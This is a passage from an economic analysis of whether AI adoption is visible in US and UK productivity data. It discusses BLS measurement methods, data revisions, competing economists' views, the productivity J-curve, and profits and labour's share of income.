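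Early in 2025, UK executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% and cut employment by 0.8% over three years. By the winter, they expected a 1.9% productivity gain and a 1.4% employment cut. In slides from June 2026, Yotzov and colleagues described plans to run the survey again from May to July and add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The paper's NBER page now lists four more co-authors, which suggests a revision that includes the new countries.

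In the first wave, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the past three years, and 60% expected none over the next three, which run until about the end of 2028. If they were right, the share who report no effect should fall steadily from 89% towards 60%, so repeated surveys can test the forecasts before that date.

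## What national productivity statistics show

Executives credited AI with a small gain in revenue per employee in 2025 and expected a gain about three times as large in 2026. If they are right about firms in general, national productivity should be growing faster. US labour productivity grew by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same as over the previous year. In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

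### How BLS calculates output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. *Productivity and Costs* (BLS, 2026) explains that both come from other surveys and agencies. The most widely quoted figure is for nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025. To measure their output, BLS starts with GDP and subtracts the output of farms, government, non-profit institutions and households, so the result is value added, not sales.

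To measure hours worked, BLS starts with a monthly survey of employers, which gives the number of jobs and the hours paid. It subtracts paid leave, adds unpaid overtime, and uses a survey of households to add the self-employed and unpaid workers in family businesses. If an employee finishes her work early because of AI and spends the last hour of the day reading the news, that hour still counts as worked. The office workers in Dillon and colleagues' trial who used AI to cut their evening work would raise measured productivity only if they reported shorter hours in the household survey.

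### Why one quarter says little

BLS reports quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. The 4.9% annual rate is a rise of 1.2% in three months. Annualising also magnifies errors. If BLS overestimates output in one quarter by 0.1%, the growth rate for that quarter is about 0.4 percentage points too high, and the next quarter's is too low by the same amount.

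Early estimates often miss by more than that. In November, BLS put third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%. In December, it raised the figure to 4.9% because estimated GDP growth had risen from 3.4% to 4.3%. The revision to productivity growth equals about 0.3% of one quarter's output.

| Quarter | First estimate, annualised | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
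| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The first-quarter productivity figure is still sometimes quoted as 0.3%. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had cut it to that level in June because of a lower estimate of output. By the September edition of the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the figure was back to its original 0.8%, and output growth was also back to its original estimate.

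The March 2026 revision to productivity came from lower figures for hours worked. Once a year, BLS corrects its monthly survey of employers using more complete job records. This time the correction cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, as Ma reports. The difference is about 0.3% of private-sector employment. BLS lowered its figures for hours in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged. The same output from fewer hours means higher productivity, so productivity growth for 2024 rose from 2.8% to 3.0%.

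The next release lowered estimated productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8% because output was revised down, according to BLS text reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Any view of AI based on the early March figures therefore relied on an estimate that was revised within a month.

### The record since 2023

The table combines the latest figures from these releases. The figures for 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 are from March 2026, and BLS may have revised some of them since.

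| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.9% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 0.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | −0.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 2026 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 4.9% | – | – |

Over four years, the quarterly growth rate has averaged 4.7% in third quarters and 0.3% in first quarters, even though BLS seasonally adjusts the data. The adjustment may be incomplete, though four years are too few to rule out chance. The 4.9% rate is close to the third-quarter average, so neither it nor the weak start to 2026 is good evidence of a surge or a slump. Measuring growth over four quarters avoids most of this problem.

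Productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, even though firms were using much more AI. Growth was fastest in the last three quarters of 2023, averaging 4.3%, when ChatGPT was less than 14 months old and coding agents were not yet in wide use.

How strong recent productivity growth looks depends on what it is compared with and, even more, on the starting year. BLS calculates that productivity grew by 2.1% a year between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, which is faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 but only equal to the average since 1947. Productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022, so growth to 2025 averaged 2.4% a year when measured from 2022 but only 1.4% when measured from 2021. Some of the growth since 2022 was probably a recovery from that fall.

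### The dispute over the 2025 data

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," which economists call the Solow paradox. US productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s, so the paradox can support two opposite lessons: that a useful technology can take years to affect the statistics, and that widespread use does not prove a gain. In May, Bove (2026) applied the paradox to AI in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*.

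Slok adapted Solow's line in February 2026, writing that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, and said the gains might or might not come later.

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, argued in the Financial Times the same weekend that the gains had arrived. He noted that BLS had just found that employers added very few jobs in 2025, yet GDP seemed to be growing at 3.7% in the fourth quarter. More output from almost the same labour means higher productivity. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and concluded that the economy was moving from an "investment phase" to a "harvest phase".

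That argument's claim about jobs has held up better than its claim about output. The latest estimate of GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 is 0.2%, according to a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Nonfarm business output, which excludes government, grew at a 1.5% rate. Official productivity growth for 2025 was 2.1% as an annual average, or 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, both below Brynjolfsson's 2.7%.

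Brynjolfsson had warned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend. Over the next three quarters, productivity grew at annualised rates of 0.8%, 2.1% and 4.9%. The average is close to his 2.7%, which still supports his claim that productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s. The claim that 2025 was a turning point is weaker, because growth was at least as fast in 2024.

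Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had doubted that AI was visible in national data, changed his mind after the March revision. According to Imas's summary of his figures, productivity was 2.2% higher than the Congressional Budget Office had predicted in January 2020. It had grown by 2.8% in one year, 2.5% a year over two years and 2.2% a year over six. Furman also compared the latest quarter with the peak before the pandemic, which removes much of the distortion from recessions and recoveries. On that basis, the current period was the second best since 1973, after the dotcom boom. He also gave weight to studies of individual businesses.

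The later revision reduced Furman's one-year figure from 2.8% to 2.5% and would have narrowed the gap with the CBO forecast to about 2%. He is still right that productivity is clearly higher than economists expected before the pandemic. But a 2% gap that opened over six years could have many causes, and ChatGPT didn't exist for almost half of that time. Evidence linking the gap to AI has to come from the business studies, and their results are mixed.

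Slok's original position has become harder to defend. An AI effect could look like productivity growth of 2.4% with little hiring, so the data are no longer a reason to deny one. His narrower point, that nobody can see AI in these figures, still holds. Growth has stayed between 2% and 3%, while firms planned to increase AI spending per employee by half in 2026.

The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, mostly sided with the optimists in its publication *Q1 2026*. It put trend growth in nonfarm business at 2.5%, the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005, and found improvement in every sector. It also described AI adoption as limited, with early signs of benefit at a few large firms outside technology. If both findings are right, most of the improvement must have come from something other than AI, because a few firms could not have raised growth in every sector.

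### Other possible causes

BLS attributes productivity growth to many factors, including capital investment, how fully firms use their capacity, how they organise production, and workers' skill and effort. Several of these changed at the same time as AI arrived.

The business cycle may explain some of the growth in productivity. When employers are unsure that demand will last, they often ask more of their existing staff before hiring. Reuters reports that US employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026 and cut jobs in November, while output grew quickly. If employers are holding off on hiring out of caution, they will eventually hire, and productivity growth will slow.

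There may also be fewer people to hire. The CBO expects low birth rates and tighter immigration policy to hold US population growth to an average of 0.3% a year over the next decade, half the rate it had forecast a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). National output can then grow with flat employment for reasons unrelated to AI.

**The mix of workers.** Average output per hour rises when less productive people work fewer hours. Suppose people who produce half the average amount per hour account for 1% of all hours. If they lose their jobs and nothing else changes, output falls by 0.5%, hours fall by 1%, and productivity rises by about 0.5%. Weak hiring of young workers could have this effect. If AI caused some of that weak hiring, it would raise measured productivity without helping anyone work faster. BLS's yearly estimates of total factor productivity separate out changes in skills and experience,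 but they come out later.

**Data-centre investment.** Economists at the Canadian bank BMO say the investment boom is helping to raise productivity. Firms have bought a great deal of software, automation equipment and computing power since the pandemic, and the six largest US cloud companies planned to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. This investment increases the capital available per worker, which economists call capital deepening, but only part of the equipment is related to AI.

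In *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, the investment firm GSFM suspects that recent productivity growth "has more to do with math" than with AI making people better at their work, because AI investment adds to output but needs little labour. Suppose an economy produces 100 units in 100 hours, then makes one more unit of data-centre equipment in half an hour. Output per hour rises by 0.5%, although everyone else works as before.

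That growth reflects real output, but it comes from making AI equipment rather than using AI. The effect on GDP is probably smaller than the size of the boom suggests, because much of the equipment is imported and GDP excludes imports.

**Changes since the pandemic.** After 2020, many firms moved sales online, let staff work from home and automated jobs they couldn't fill, and millions of people changed employers. Such changes could take two or three years to raise productivity, which would fit the rapid growth of 2023 better than AI does. Nobody has a good measure of how much they contributed.

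Comparing industries should help to separate these causes. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, noted in February that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment fell. He thought the first job cuts there were probably a correction after overhiring in the pandemic, but that continued cuts during a boom implied a large contribution from AI. This is better evidence than a national average, but these industries, like the technology giants, also sell AI. If demand for cloud computing doubles, a data centre's sales can double with hardly any new staff, whether or not its engineers use AI.

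A stronger test would use industries that buy AI but don't sell it, such as law, accounting and insurance. If AI is responsible, productivity growth should have risen most from its pre-2023 rate in the industries that spend the most on AI per employee. A general recovery or a shortage of workers would produce that pattern only if it happened to affect the same industries most.

### How national accounts record AI spending

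Whether AI spending adds to GDP depends on whether a firm rents AI or buys equipment. Suppose the example firm, with value added of $150 million, spends $2.1 million on AI and sells no more than before. The last column assumes that US companies supply everything.

| What the firm buys | Firm's value added | Suppliers' value added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $150 million | – | $150 million |
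| AI subscriptions | $147.9 million | $2.1 million | $150 million |
| Servers and software it keeps | $150 million | $2.1 million | $152.1 million |

An AI subscription lowers the firm's value added but raises that of the AI company and its suppliers by the same amount, so total value added doesn't change. Because more people now work to produce the same total, national output per hour falls slightly. It rises only if the firm sells more or needs fewer hours of work.

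Servers and purchased software last for years, so statisticians count them as investment, which is part of GDP. The total goes up as soon as the firm buys them, even if they are unused. The total stays at $150 million if the servers are imported, and drops to $147.9 million if the subscription comes from a foreign AI company.

Firms mostly rent AI, so their own spending adds little to GDP directly. But the data centres that AI companies and cloud providers build to serve them count as investment, so GDP can rise well before those firms benefit from AI.

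GDP also doesn't subtract depreciation, the value equipment loses as it wears out or goes out of date. If the firm's $2.1 million of servers last five years, they lose an average of $420,000 in value each year. AI chips go out of date quickly, so productivity based on GDP makes the boom look somewhat better than a measure that subtracted depreciation would.

### The productivity J-curve

National productivity can follow a J-curve too, because national accounts omit some investment. When employees spend months preparing a firm for AI, the accounts include their hours but usually not what they built. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how measured productivity dips while firms make this unrecorded investment, then rises faster than true productivity once the investment raises output.

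Suppose the example firm's employees work 2 million hours a year, so its value added of $150 million comes to $75 an hour. In years 1 and 2, they spend 4% of their time preparing the firm for AI. By year 3, they are spending all their time on their usual work again. Compared with the start, that usual work is 2% more productive in year 2 and 4% more productive in year 3.

| Year | Recorded output per hour | Output including the unrecorded investment | Recorded growth | True growth |
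|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $75.00 | $75.00 | – | – |
| 1 | $72.00 | $75.00 | −4.0% | 0% |
| 2 | $73.44 | $76.50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | $78.00 | $78.00 | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Both measures end 4% higher than they began, so the accounts record the correct total gain but at the wrong times. A statistician who saw only year 1 would think AI had done harm. One who saw only year 3 would overestimate its benefit threefold and credit the gain to total factor productivity, because the accounts show no new capital.

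The mechanism seems to have mattered for earlier computers. According to Imas, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level after adjusting for unrecorded investment related to software and hardware.

It is less clear whether the recent data fit a pattern in which measured productivity dips while firms invest in AI and rises afterward. US productivity fell in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and has grown every year since, so there was no obvious AI-related dip to recover from. The rise should also begin when firms finish investing, yet they were still increasing their AI spending rapidly in 2026. If each dollar firms spend on AI comes with a dollar of unrecorded staff time, the Atlanta Fed survey's estimates imply that this time would be worth about $96 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, or about 0.4% of nonfarm business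 output. Measured growth would then be about 0.4 percentage points too low in 2026.

True growth could therefore be higher than the official figures. The J-curve also predicts that measured growth will look weak while investment is rising, so the strong 2025 figures do not fit it unless early gains were already large enough to outweigh that effect.

The theory is hard to disprove using national data, because weak growth can be attributed to the investment phase and strong growth to the later gains. A proper test needs a direct measure of the unrecorded work, such as the hours that staff spend on AI training and redesigning processes. If the theory is right, measured productivity should dip first and grow faster later in the firms and industries that put in the most hours.

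### Whether an AI effect would be visible

The gains implied by the finance chiefs' survey answers would add 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth in nonfarm business in 2025 and 1.8 points in 2026. This assumes that the surveyed firms are typical of nonfarm business and that value added per hour rises as fast as revenue per employee. For GDP as a whole, the contributions would be about a quarter smaller.

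Other estimates are mostly lower. The gain executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues comes to only about 0.1 points a year. BMO says most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 points a year over the next decade. Imas cites an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI added 0.01 points to total factor productivity growth in 2025. Imas also cites a 2025 St. Louis Fed calculation that generative AI might have raised labour productivity by up to 1.1% to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, but the Fed's figure relies on workers' own estimates of the time they save.

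| Estimate | Contribution to yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.01 |
| Yotzov and colleagues, past three years | about 0.1 |
| BMO, next decade | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| St. Louis Fed, spread over three years | about 0.4 |
| Baslandze and colleagues, 2025 | 0.6 |
| Baslandze and colleagues, 2026 forecast | 1.8 |

Four-quarter productivity growth ranged from 2.0% to 3.5% between late 2023 and the end of 2025. Routine revisions can be as large as 0.3 points, as in December, when BLS raised the latest figure from 2.1% to 2.4%. An AI contribution of 0.1 to 0.4 points would be too small to detect in data that vary this much. A contribution of 0.6 points is plausible, but it would also be easy to miss. Subtracting 0.6 points from 2025 growth of 2.1% leaves 1.5%, the average from 2007 to 2019. This doesn't prove that AI contributed that much, because the same subtraction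 leaves 2.4% for 2024, when AI presumably contributed less.

If AI's contribution had risen from 0.6 points to the 1.8 points executives forecast for 2026, productivity growth should have risen by 1.2 points, other things being equal. Instead, growth over four quarters was 2.4% in the third quarter of both years. If AI contributed 1.8 points of that in 2026, everything else contributed only 0.6 points, well below the normal rate. It seems more likely that executives expected too much of AI in 2026 than that other sources of growth weakened sharply, but the year isn't over and BLS will revise these figures again.

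Brynjolfsson's own description of AI use also makes a large effect unlikely so far. He finds that many businesses use AI minimally, while a "small cohort of power users" have AI agents carry out whole processes. If those power users produced 2% of national output, their productivity would have to rise by 30% in a single year to add 0.6 percentage points to national growth.

### Profits and labour's share of income

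Nationally, profits have recently grown much faster than productivity. BLS calculates unit profits, the profit that corporations outside finance make on each unit of real output. Unit profits rose by 17.8% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, the fastest increase since 2021, while productivity at the same corporations rose by 3.1%. Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, however, unit profits didn't change, while nonfarm productivity grew by 2.4%.

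Labour's share of income has fallen while profits have risen. BLS data show that pay and benefits made up 52.8% of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy, in the third quarter. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the BLS measure leaves out government and households and adds an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their work.

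Price rises, rather than companies replacing staff with AI, could explain record profits and a record low share for labour. Suppose a product sells for $100, of which $60 pays for labour, $25 covers other costs and $15 is profit. If the price and the other costs rise by 4% and the cost of labour stays at $60, profit rises by 20% to $18, and labour's share of the price falls from 60% to 57.7%.

Labour cost per unit can stay at $60 whether hourly pay and output per hour both rise by 3% or neither rises. Unit profits and labour's share change by the same amount in both cases, so they can't show whether productivity has grown, let alone whether AI was the reason.

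Prices clearly affected profits in 2026. In the second quarter, profit per unit of output grew at an annual rate of 43.0%, or about 9% in three months. Hourly pay in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 2.6%, but its purchasing power fell at a rate of 3.3%, so consumer prices were rising at a rate of about 6%. Over the full year, output per hour rose 2.2% while the purchasing power of hourly pay fell 0.1%. Employees therefore got none of the productivity gain, whatever caused it.

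AI could have contributed to this. Employees who fear that AI will replace them may accept smaller raises, which would raise profits even at firms where AI does no useful work. A weak job market would have the same effect without AI, and labour's share was falling long before companies could buy generative AI. The profit figures also include the technology giants, so they can rise quickly even if margins at the S&P 493 stay flat.
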